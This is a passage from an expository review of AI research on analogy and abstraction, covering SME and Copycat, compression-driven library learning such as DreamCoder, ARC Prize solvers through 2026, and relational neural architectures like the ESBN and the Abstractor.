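In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected that SME's abstractions are supplied by the people who write its input. They argued that the hard part of analogy is deciding how to describe a situation, and that the right description depends on what it is being compared with. Whoever wrote the input for the atom had already decided that the electron revolves around the nucleus, used "attracts" for both gravity and electrical force, and left out almost everything irrelevant, so SME only had to match the two descriptions. Hofstadter was not a neutral critic, since Copycat was his alternative to SME, but the objection does not depend on whether Copycat does better.

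In one experiment, Falkenhainer and colleagues gave SME an analogy between water flowing from a beaker to a vial and heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. The beaker has a higher pressure and a larger diameter than the vial. Under the standard rules, the program's best mapping correctly paired pressure with temperature. When the researchers let relations with different names match, the program found 26 mappings, and four tied for first place, two based on pressure and two on diameter. Much of SME's ability to find the right analogy therefore came from the names people had given to the relations.

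Mitchell shows in her 2021 review that the form of a description can also matter a great deal. One could describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation between three things: the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County. Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders, which one might write as a relation between two things. SME would not pair these relations because they link different numbers of things, although people see the connection immediately.

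Kenneth Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998 that a separate mapping program can still take part in a cycle, in which a system maps two descriptions, revises them if they fit badly, and maps them again. They also thought the rival idea that analogy is a form of high-level perception was too vague to be a technical proposal, and they argued for a mapping process that works in any domain rather than one specific to letters.

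PHINEAS, a program that used SME to learn physics, shows how such a cycle can work. It received measurements of a hot horseshoe cooling in water but had no theory of heat flow. SME first matched these measurements with an earlier case of water flowing between containers, pairing temperature with pressure. PHINEAS used SME again to carry over its theory of water flow. The resulting theory included an unknown counterpart to the pipe that carried the water, so PHINEAS searched its knowledge of paths and concluded that heat could pass through physical contact, a detail that the analogy led it to add to its description of the new situation.

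SME has also worked on descriptions that other programs produced. Falkenhainer and colleagues found that descriptions from a physics simulator led to fewer spurious mappings than many written by hand. Mitchell's review covers a system by Andrew Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. A program called CogSketch described the shapes, and SME did the mapping. However, people had already divided the images into objects, and CogSketch looked for attributes and relations from a list that its programmers had written.

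The reply therefore answers part of the objection. Description can be separated from mapping, and nobody has to tailor each description to its analogy, but people chose the vocabulary in all of these systems.

### The same test for Copycat

Copycat builds more of its own description of a problem than SME does. It has to make decisions that SME doesn't, such as whether to treat "jjj" as three letters or one group, and whether the length of a group matters. In the "xyz" problem, it also has to discover that a corresponds to z.

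Copycat's designers wrote the concepts it chooses between, such as "successor", "group" and "opposite", into its network, along with the links that allow "successor" to slip to "predecessor". They also gave each concept a fixed "depth", a measure of how abstract it is. Once active, deep concepts stay active longer and have more influence on what the program does next. Hofstadter and Mitchell explain that they gave high values to concepts they had seen recur across many situations and provide the best insights. Copycat finds the route to "wyz", but each step of that route was available from the start. The version Mitchell described in 2001 also assumed that exactly one letter changes in the example.

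Hofstadter and Mitchell defend the small domain by saying that it stands for others. "Successor", for instance, represents any relation other than sameness, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of". But many other facts about parents and neighbours could matter to an analogy, and a model of letters does not show how a program would choose among them. In 1993 Mitchell extended the charge of hand-made representations to ACME, which Holyoak had helped to develop. Burns and Holyoak responded in *Competing Models of Analogy* (1994) by running ACME on letter strings, Copycat's only domain.

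### Why the programs stayed small

SME showed that a program can find an analogy from relations alone, without knowing what the words mean, once someone has written suitable descriptions. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) argue that its main principles, one-to-one mapping and systematicity, hold across a surprisingly broad range of mental processes, from visual perception to changes in people's concepts. Copycat showed that a program can build a description and a mapping together, each influencing the other, without examining every possibility.

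Neither result removed the need to write the knowledge by hand. SME also has a search problem. If two descriptions each contain N unconnected items, and any item in one can match any item in the other, there are N! complete mappings, or 3,628,800 for ten items. Rich, connected descriptions reduce this number, and the examples in the 1989 paper took a few seconds each. SME therefore works best when somebody has already organized the knowledge well.

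Copycat avoids exhaustive search, but its knowledge covers only letters and small numbers. In 2001 Mitchell wrote that no one had yet shown that such a system would work with a much larger set of concepts, though she believed it would. Her review twenty years later still lists the hand-built network as a limitation, along with complicated and somewhat ad hoc tuning. Copycat is also given both situations to compare, whereas a person usually has to recall a useful one, which is often the hardest step. Holyoak and Mary Gick gave volunteers a puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays that also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People found it much more often if they had first read about a general who divides his army to attack a fortress from several sides, but people generally struggle to recall such analogies without help.

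The review also concluded in 2021 that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. At that time, researchers did not yet commonly give language models letter-string tests. Holyoak now says such models perform roughly as well as college students on new analogy problems, but that they have yet to notice, unprompted, an analogy that advances knowledge.

Copycat starts every run with the same 60 concepts, however many problems it has solved. SEQL, a program that used SME, went a little further by forming general descriptions from several examples. But matching can only extract patterns that the existing vocabulary can express. To expand that vocabulary, a program needs some way to decide whether a new concept is worth adding.

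## Systems that form new concepts by compression and program search

One way to judge a new concept is to ask whether naming it makes everything else shorter to write. Programmers apply this test informally when they notice they have typed the same lines several times and turn them into a function. Some programs apply it automatically and can therefore extend the vocabulary their designers gave them, which SME and Copycat could not do.

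### When a concept pays for itself

Suppose a system has solved n tasks by writing a program for each. The description length L of what it knows is the number of symbols in its library of named concepts plus the number in the programs that use those names:

L = |library| + |p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|

A concept belongs in the library if adding it makes L smaller. Three programs of 14 symbols each take 3 × 14 = 42 symbols when written in full. If they share a fragment of 10 symbols, defining it as a concept takes 11 symbols, 10 for the fragment and one for its name. Each program then shrinks to five symbols, the name and its four other symbols, so the total is 11 + 3 × 5 = 26. If only one program contains the fragment, defining it raises the total for that program from 14 to 11 + 5 = 16, so the fragment does not belong in the library.

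Naming a fragment of k symbols that occurs m times shortens the total description if m(k − 1) is greater than k + 1. A ten-symbol fragment needs to occur only twice for naming it to save space, but a two-symbol fragment needs to occur four times.

The fragments need not be identical. If each of the three has a different colour in one position, the definition can leave that position open. The definition still takes up 11 symbols, and each program now takes six because it has to supply the colour, for a total of 29. The concept now applies to any colour, so it is a rule with a variable and not just an abbreviation.

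Shorter programs are also easier to find. In a language with 10 symbols, a 14-symbol program is one of 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, strings of that length. Naming the fragment adds an eleventh symbol but shortens the program to five symbols, so it is now one of only 11⁵ = 161,051 strings. But the new name slows the search for programs that don't use it. A 14-symbol program of that kind is now one of 11¹⁴ strings, almost four times as many as before, so a library full of rarely used concepts makes search slower.

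Most systems measure length in bits, which lets them give common concepts shorter codes. They also count the bits needed to correct any errors the programs make. If a theory that takes b bits to state has a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ, the shortest total description is also the most probable explanation of the data.

### DreamCoder and its successors

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, builds a library on this principle. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each consisting of example inputs and outputs, and repeats a cycle:

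1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the likeliest ones first.
2. It rewrites its solutions in many equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and adds a part to the library if that shortens the total.
3. It trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which library functions the solution will use. The network learns from tasks already solved and from "dreams", which are random programs built from the library together with the outputs they produce. Its predictions guide the next search.

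Because new concepts can use earlier ones, the library grows in layers. While learning to process lists, DreamCoder found a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. A program can then sort a list by taking the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. Written in the original language, this program would need 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

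DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 programming competition before it had learned a library and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Under the competition's more generous limits it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best hand-engineered entry. It also recovered 93% of 60 physical laws and formulas from numerical examples, starting from arithmetic and general functions for lists. In doing so it formed concepts from vector algebra, and then a schema for inverse-square laws that covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. DreamCoder found on its own what these two forces have in common, whereas SME could match the solar system with the atom only because a person had written "attracts" in both descriptions.

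The search takes a lot of computation, however. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, along with 20 simple programming tasks. It rediscovered standard functions such as "fold", which combines the items of a list one at a time, but this took about five days on 64 processors.

Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, speeds up the compression step. DreamCoder's rewriting produces an enormous number of equivalent programs. Stitch instead starts with a blank pattern that matches everything and fills it in one piece at a time. At each stage it calculates the most that any completion could save, and abandons the pattern if another has already saved more. Bowers and colleagues reported that it ran a thousand to ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory,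 and compressed about as well or better. However, Stitch compares programs as written, so it can miss a shared idea that two programs express differently.

LILO, a 2024 system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, also changes how the search works. A language model proposes programs, Stitch compresses them, and the language model then gives each new function a readable name and description. In text-editing tasks, for example, the fragment "a or e or i or o or u" keeps recurring, and LILO can name it as a pattern for vowels. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder on average in text editing, drawing and reasoning about scenes. The language model used the functions better when they had names than when they were labelled only with numbers. But it had already learned about vowels from text that people wrote, so although compression selects which concepts LILO keeps, much of their meaning comes from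 that text.

### Working on one puzzle at a time

Learning a library requires many tasks with parts in common. ARC only partly meets this requirement, because each puzzle has its own rule, though the rules draw on shared ingredients such as objects, counting and symmetry. A foundation that Chollet co-founded runs an annual contest on these puzzles, the ARC Prize. The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Anyone can see the public puzzles. The semi-private ones may have leaked because they have passed through commercial AI services, and the private ones are used for final scoring. Solvers get two attempts at each new grid.

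*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the refinement loop as the year's central theme. In this loop, a system proposes a program, checks it against the demonstration pairs, uses the result to improve the program, and repeats. "Program" here includes Python code, English instructions and neural network weights.

A wrong program can pass this check, as the mistaken rule about blue cells would in the invented puzzle with the blue blocks. A system therefore needs some basis besides fit for preferring the right rule, and each of the 2025 systems used a different one.

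SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, uses a language model to write and revise thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, then trains the model on the results, including the failures. A program that gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle with those outputs, so every attempt can become a training example. The model gets better at writing such programs without anyone supplying solutions. SOAR's developers reported that it solved up to 52% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize foundation's analysis (ARC Prize, 2025) also gives its performance as up to 52%, but Chollet and colleagues describe the figure as an improvement of up to 52%.

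Eric Pang's solver, which he based on DreamCoder, has a language model write Python programs and builds a library of them that people can read. It uses these programs to guide its work on other puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists its scores as 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A rival system by Jeremy Berman, which revises instructions written in English, scored slightly higher on both, with 79.6% and 29.4%, so a library is not necessary for scores at this level.

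CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, applies description length to one puzzle at a time. A randomly initialized network with only 76,000 weights learns to produce all the puzzle's grids from a compact code. Training penalizes the information in the code and the weights, as well as errors in the known grids. Together these penalties approximate the length of the shortest message from which someone could rebuild the puzzle. Training has no target for the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever fits its compressed description. CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on one gaming graphics card, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also quotes 34% for ARC-AGI-1, but that figure comes from the easier training puzzles.

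CompressARC is the purest test of compression among these systems because it uses no other puzzles and no text. It shows that compression alone can find some rules. But it retains nothing after each puzzle, so it never uses one concept to build another.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has seven million weights and applies them repeatedly. It starts with a rough answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to update the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The recursion may matter less than the name suggests, since Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same ARC-AGI-1 score from a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half, with a learned label for each puzzle.

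NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how it works. The team trained a language model with four billion weights to output grids, using 3.26 million examples made largely from synthetic puzzles. For each test puzzle, NVARC trains a small set of extra weights on the demonstrations and generates answers to which the model assigns a high probability. It then computes how likely each answer is in several rotated or reflected versions of the puzzle and picks the one that stays likely in all of them. NVARC never writes down a rule, so any concept it may form for a puzzle exists only in its weights.

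### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a puzzle solver that uses no neural network. AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle, counting both the length of the program and the errors it leaves. It uses evolutionary search, keeping the better candidates and varying them. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on notions such as movement and counting, guide the search. AlexNot produces several weighted hypotheses rather than one, and a person can read every step.

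AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. Case and Danger compare this score with the third-place score in 2025, 12.64%, but that team was tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. But according to Nguyen and Trinh, the released version of NVARC has reached 29.72% by itself, and identical runs of such a system vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A single run that scores about two points higher is therefore weak evidence that the combination is better, though it may well be.

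AlexNot's low cost is more impressive than its score. A variant recovered known differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, so the method is not limited to coloured grids.

### The Fields Model result

The foundation announced the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Chen's system infers each puzzle's rule from its demonstrations and applies it to the new grid. It uses openly available AI models and runs without an internet connection. A contest run has at most 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

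Much of the rise from 24% to 91% in a year probably came from better open models and better use of the time allowed, rather than from a new idea about abstraction. Nguyen and Trinh, who worked within the same limits, tested three models on the semi-private puzzles. A version of NVARC with further training averaged 33.06%. A newer reasoning model with 27 billion weights rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because Nguyen and Trinh changed how they ran it, for example by giving every puzzle one long attempt before any puzzle got a second. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a still larger model that could check its programs with a tool.

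| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | ARC-AGI-1, public | 52% | thousands of programs per puzzle |
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming card |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1, public | 45% | about three days' training on four data-centre processors |
| Pang's solver | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% | $2.56 per puzzle |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 per puzzle |
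| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | at most 12 hours per contest run |

Fields Model's score shows that a machine with modest hardware can infer most of these hidden rules, but not that compression is the way to do it. CompressARC and AlexNot, which rely most directly on description length, are very small and cheap to run but solve far fewer puzzles than systems that start from a large trained model. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of 2025 reasoning systems depends on how well their training data cover a subject. If so, the strongest solvers have many parts of a rule before they see the puzzle, much as LILO's language model had already learned about vowels.

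### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the blue-block puzzle, if the language has a word for "connected block", the rule "give the block the lone cell's colour and erase the lone cell" takes a few symbols. If the language has words only for cells and colours, a program must first define what it means for cells to be connected, which makes this rule much longer than the mistaken rule about blue. Choosing the shortest description therefore leads to a different rule in each language.

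A mathematical result limits how much the choice of language matters. In any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of symbols, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters with a million examples, but with only two or three pairs of small grids, it can be larger than the whole solution.

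The designers of these systems therefore still build in a good deal. AlexNot comes with pattern-matchers. CompressARC has no words, but Liao and Gu designed its network to treat all colours alike, and all orientations alike, unless something in the puzzle distinguishes them. This is legitimate in a contest, since ARC is meant to assume the basic notions of objects and number that Chollet and colleagues say children typically acquire before age four. But building those notions into a system doesn't show how anyone could form them.

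### The cost of searching

Even a good language contains too many programs to try them all. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a language for ARC-like rules in which just one of seven families contains 88.4 million programs. Many of these programs are redundant. When they tested 89,600 structurally distinct candidates on a set of grids, nearly two in five behaved like another candidate, sometimes after a rotation or reflection. A search that doesn't detect such duplicates wastes much of its time.

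If the first search finds no solutions, the system has nothing to compress and no concepts to add to its library, so the next search is no easier. DreamCoder therefore needs some tasks that are easy in its starting language, as well as harder ones that reuse the same parts. Language models avoid this problem by proposing plausible programs from the start, but this makes them depend on what people have already written.

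Adding more rules doesn't necessarily help either. Nguyen and Trinh chose 12,000 rules that behaved differently from one another and generated 95,993 puzzles from them, hoping to improve NVARC by training it on these puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised NVARC's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but a version trained on both the real and synthetic puzzles scored only 28.61%. The synthetic puzzles may have been too unlike ARC. The output had the same dimensions as the input in about 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

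### Useful concepts that do not compress

Some fragments compress programs well without explaining any particular puzzle's rule. For example, almost every program that edits a grid loops through its rows and columns, so a compressor will name that loop early on. But a concept that has occurred only once never yields a saving under the formula, even if the next task needs it. Scientists often keep an idea for years before they find a second use for it.

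Description length also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every continuation to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move. A player is much better off with a long list of concepts such as "pin" and "passed pawn". Mathematicians keep both subtraction and negative numbers, though each can be defined using the other, because having both saves work.

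A system choosing abstractions could count running time as well as program length, and could estimate which tasks it will face in future, though the estimate is harder. DreamCoder formed the concept of an inverse-square law because Ellis and colleagues had taken its 60 tasks from physics formula sheets, where such laws are common. It would have formed other concepts if the tasks had come from a different field, so the choice of tasks strongly influences which abstractions are worth having.

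## Neural networks built to handle relations

DreamCoder and the analogy programs started with symbols and variables that people wrote. Neural networks start without them, and critics have argued since the 1980s that ordinary networks therefore cannot learn abstract rules the way people do. Some researchers have responded by redesigning the network, and others by changing how they train it.

### The systematicity challenge

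Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks do not explain it. A language of thought explains it, because both thoughts combine the same symbols in the same way. A network could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Training might enable the network to represent both, but nothing about networks in general guarantees this.

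*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are no alternative to one. Engineers have less reason to worry about this, because a network that learns to handle symbols is useful whether or not it proves Fodor wrong. But early networks that could bind items to roles, such as those using tensor products, mostly relied on roles and fillers people had chosen in advance, so they did not show that a network could learn them.

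### The bit that never learns

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) objected that although an ordinary network with the right weights can copy any number it receives, training may never find those weights. His example in *Relations between Variables* (2003) has four binary numbers, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. When he asked people what should go with 1111, they answered 1111, but 1110 would fit the examples just as well because all four end in 0.

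A small network shows what goes wrong. It has four input units, x₁ to x₄, and four output units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. If tᵢ is the correct output, yᵢ the actual output and η a small step size, training changes the weight from input j to output i by

Δwᵢⱼ = η(tᵢ − yᵢ)xⱼ

An even number ends in 0, so x₄ is always 0 and the weights on the four connections from x₄ never change. Suppose those weights start at 0.1, and the network trains on all eight even numbers from 0 to 14 until it copies them perfectly. The biases end up at 0, and the weights are:

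```
          from x₁   from x₂   from x₃   from x₄
to y₁        1         0         0        0.1
to y₂        0         1         0        0.1
to y₃        0         0         1        0.1
to y₄        0         0         0        0.1
```

For 1111, the outputs are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, which round to 1110. The connection from x₄ to y₄ needs a weight of 1 but is still at 0.1. The network has turned 15 into 14, and it would also turn 7 into 6. It has learned to leave even numbers alone and subtract one from odd numbers. Marcus mentions this rule in his 1998 paper as one that fits such examples but that people would not guess. Extra layers don't solve the problem, because x₄ still contributes nothing during training and the network still learns to keep y₄ off.

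A network trained on only some of the even numbers can still often copy the rest, because each of the first three units was on in some example. The failure also depends on how the designer encodes the input. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, the network only has to learn the w in y = wx. It can learn w = 1 from 2, 4, 6 and 8, and will then copy 7 correctly. Marcus accepts this but points out that such a simple network cannot learn arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers.

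*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves a more general version of the argument for a broad class of learning methods. In its experiments, networks that gave each item its own unit could not extend a rule about identical items beyond the training set, while networks whose items shared units partly succeeded. If each syllable has its own unit, a syllable absent from training presents the same problem as the fourth bit.

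### Passing on only the comparisons

A designer can avoid this problem by preventing the part of the network that learns the rule from seeing the items. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call any mechanism that does this a relational bottleneck. An encoder φ turns each item into a vector. The network then computes the inner product of every pair of vectors, and later layers receive only the results:

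R(i, j) = φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ)

Suppose the encoder gives every syllable a vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to the vectors of all other syllables. Each entry is then 1 if the two syllables match and 0 if they don't:

```
ABA ("ga ti ga")        ABB ("ga ti ti")
    1  0  1                 1  0  0
    0  1  0                 0  1  1
    1  0  1                 0  1  1
```

"Wo fe wo" produces the same matrix as "ga ti ga", so later layers that have learned to output "ABA" for one must also output it for the other. The matrix is an abstraction in the strict sense, since it records which positions match and drops the syllables. In practice, encoders give similar items similar vectors, so sequences with the same pattern but different syllables produce only roughly the same matrix.

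Webb and colleagues connect the idea to information theory, where a good summary Z of an input X for predicting Y is one that minimizes

I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y)

Here I measures how much information one variable contains about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Finding the best summary of something like an image is usually too hard. But if a task depends only on relations, a designer knows in advance that the comparisons are sufficient and can build them into the network.

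Inner products matter here because they can only compare items. The Relation Network, an earlier design, fed each pair of items to a general-purpose network, which could also pass on details of the items themselves. During training, the model often learned shortcuts that relied on those details.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built a network that follows this principle. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN, has a memory that pairs the code for each image with a second code, which comes to act as the name of a role. It processes a puzzle one image at a time:

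1. The encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. The network compares this vector with the image vectors in memory and retrieves the role codes stored beside them, giving more weight to closer matches. It also computes a confidence value for the match.
3. The controller, a recurrent network, receives the retrieved role code and the confidence value, but never the image vector.
4. The network stores the new image vector beside a role code that the controller has produced.

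In an ABA sequence, the third image matches the first, so the controller receives the role code for "first" with high confidence. In ABB, the controller receives the code for "second". The confidence value is needed because the memory always returns something, even for a poor match. Without the confidence value, the ESBN could not learn to tell whether two images were the same, though it still learned the ABA and ABB rules.

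Webb and colleagues tested the network on 100 images of written characters. In the hardest version of each task, it trained on two or five of them and then had to apply the rule to the others. The transformer and the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, received the same training:

| Task | Images in training | Chance | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two images the same? | 2 | 50% | 100.0% | 72.3% | 54.8% |
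| Which pair has the same relation as this pair? | 5 | 50% | 95.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% |
| Which of three images is missing from the second row? | 5 | 25% | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| Which image completes the ABA, ABB or AAA pattern? | 5 | 25% | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

With only two images, the same-or-different task has just four possible training problems. The transformer could learn the patterns, since it scored 98.3% on the last task when all 100 images appeared in training. But it did not learn a version of the rule that worked for unfamiliar images.

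In another experiment, the encoder had random, untrained weights. The ESBN still completed every pattern correctly with new images, while the transformer's accuracy fell to 27.5%, close to chance. The ESBN's success therefore did not depend on learning what characters look like. The role codes it stored for the first three images were also nearly the same in training and testing, even though the images were completely different.

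Part of the success came from a separate technique, temporal context normalization, which rescales each number in an image's code according to how that number varies among the images in the same puzzle. Without it, the ESBN scored 95.2% on the last task but dropped to chance on the first two and to 62.0% on the third. Normalization helped nearly every model, though Webb and colleagues say that some might have done better without it after more tuning. Because normalization also makes each image's code depend on the other images, the table shows the combined effect of two relational devices.

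The ESBN also learned to count in a way that resembles how children learn. Children who can already recite the number words still learn slowly, in stages, to hand over one object, then two, then three. At around five objects, they begin to master larger numbers quickly. In a simulation of this task, the ESBN showed a similar speed-up after five, while a transformer took about the same time to learn each number and an LSTM took longer with each new one.

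The problems were simple, and each image contained one object. A strict bottleneck also prevents the controller from using what it knows about the items, whereas people reason differently about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Webb and colleagues suggest letting some of that information through, which would give up part of the guarantee.

### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, adapted the idea to transformers. An ordinary attention head adds up vectors vⱼ that carry the items' content, each with its weight αᵢⱼ. Their module, the Abstractor, replaces each vⱼ with a vector sⱼ, which they call a symbol:

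Aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ

In the simplest version, sⱼ depends only on position. Suppose a head divides its weight equally among positions with matching syllables. At the third position of "ga ti ga", an ordinary head produces ½v(ga) + ½v(ga) = v(ga), and for "wo fe wo" it produces v(wo). The Abstractor produces ½s₁ + ½s₃ for both strings. For any ABB string it produces ½s₂ + ½s₃, so later layers can distinguish ABA from ABB without access to the syllables.

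The Abstractor can also represent relations that have a direction, such as "greater than". A plain inner product cannot, because it gives the same result in either order. The Abstractor encodes the two items differently, with φ for the left and ψ for the right, so φ(a) · ψ(b) need not equal φ(b) · ψ(a). In one test, Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random vectors in a fixed order and trained networks on up to half of the possible pairs. The Abstractor learned to order pairs it had not seen, while a network that used plain inner products could not learn the task. This test is less demanding than the ESBN's, because every object could have appeared in training and only the pairs were new.

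The Abstractor also needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn to sort lists of ten objects. Training first on a slightly different ordering helped the Abstractor learn the new one but did not help the transformer. On the card game Set, where three cards must be all alike or all different in each of four attributes, the Abstractor learned almost as efficiently as a network that was given the relevant relations directly.

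Few practical tasks depend on relations alone, so for mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials, Altabaa and colleagues added an Abstractor to a transformer and let the rest of the network see the symbols in the problem. On all five types of problem, the combination learned faster than a transformer with about the same number of weights. This suggests that a relational component can help when the bottleneck is only partial. But the test problems were new examples of familiar types, so the result provides little evidence about out-of-distribution generalization.

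*A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck also leads networks to represent features such as colour and shape separately. In the brain, this kind of factorized code makes a variable readable in new conditions.

### Matrix puzzles and a faulty shortcut

In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind released Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a collection of puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, with 1.2 million for training. Each puzzle has eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. Their best network, which compared pairs of panels, scored 62.6% when the test puzzles resembled those in training, but only 17.2% when the test used colours and sizes outside the training range.

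RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, has 70,000 puzzles with more varied layouts. Networks soon scored above the human average of about 84%, but the solution could be worked out from the answer choices alone. The designers had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle and the wrong ones include a large black square, a small black triangle and a large white triangle. Most of the choices are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can pick the large black triangle without looking at the puzzle.

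Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that networks could exploit this. A network given only the eight answer choices solved most of the puzzles. When Hu's team rebuilt the choices so that none stood out, networks given only the choices did little better than chance. The earlier scores were therefore poor evidence that networks had found the rules in the grids, even when the networks received the whole puzzle.

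Webb and colleagues deliberately used simpler puzzles than PGM or RAVEN to isolate generalization to new items. They noted in 2020 that networks for matrix puzzles typically needed around a million examples and largely failed outside their training conditions. They did not test the ESBN on PGM or RAVEN, so their results don't show that a bottleneck would have solved them.

### Practising with a new language every time

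Changing how a network is trained may achieve what a special architecture does. Li and Webb (2026) report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that varied training data matters more than architecture for ABA and ABB rules. The best-known earlier attempt at this through training is meta-learning for compositionality, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in *Nature* in 2023. In 2018 they had found that networks that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" usually failed on "jump twice".

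One method trains an ordinary transformer on many thousands of short episodes, each with its own small invented language. An episode gives a few example phrases with their meanings, and the network has to interpret new phrases. Because a word's meaning changes between episodes, memorizing it doesn't help, and the network does better by learning to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

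Lake and Baroni compared the trained network with 25 people, who saw 14 examples in a language where words stood for coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle and "wif" a green one. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, which is an ABA pattern. A person who has learned that "zup" means yellow should be able to work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles. People's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's did 82.4% of the time.

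The network also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training episodes, so the similarity is partly a result of the design. More importantly, a transformer without a relational bottleneck could combine words correctly in a language whose rules it had not seen before.

On two standard tests of language learning, the network made errors on less than 1% of items that used a familiar kind of phrase with a word in a new role, but it failed every item that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those it had been trained on. A person who understands "the friend of John" can usually follow "the friend of the friend of John" without further training. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about this kind of open-ended ability.

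The method also does not solve the problem of the fourth bit, because the words and colours in the test had all appeared in training, though with other meanings. The ESBN can handle an item it has never seen, but only on the narrow range of tasks that comparisons alone can solve. Meta-learning covers a wider range of rules, and which ones depends on what the designers include in the practice.

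## Abstract mechanisms found inside trained language models

Large language models have no built-in relational bottleneck and are trained mostly to predict the next piece of text, yet many can continue an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary words. Anyone can read and change every number inside an openly released model, so researchers can run causal tests on it that neuroscientists can't yet run on a brain.

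### From words to roles and back

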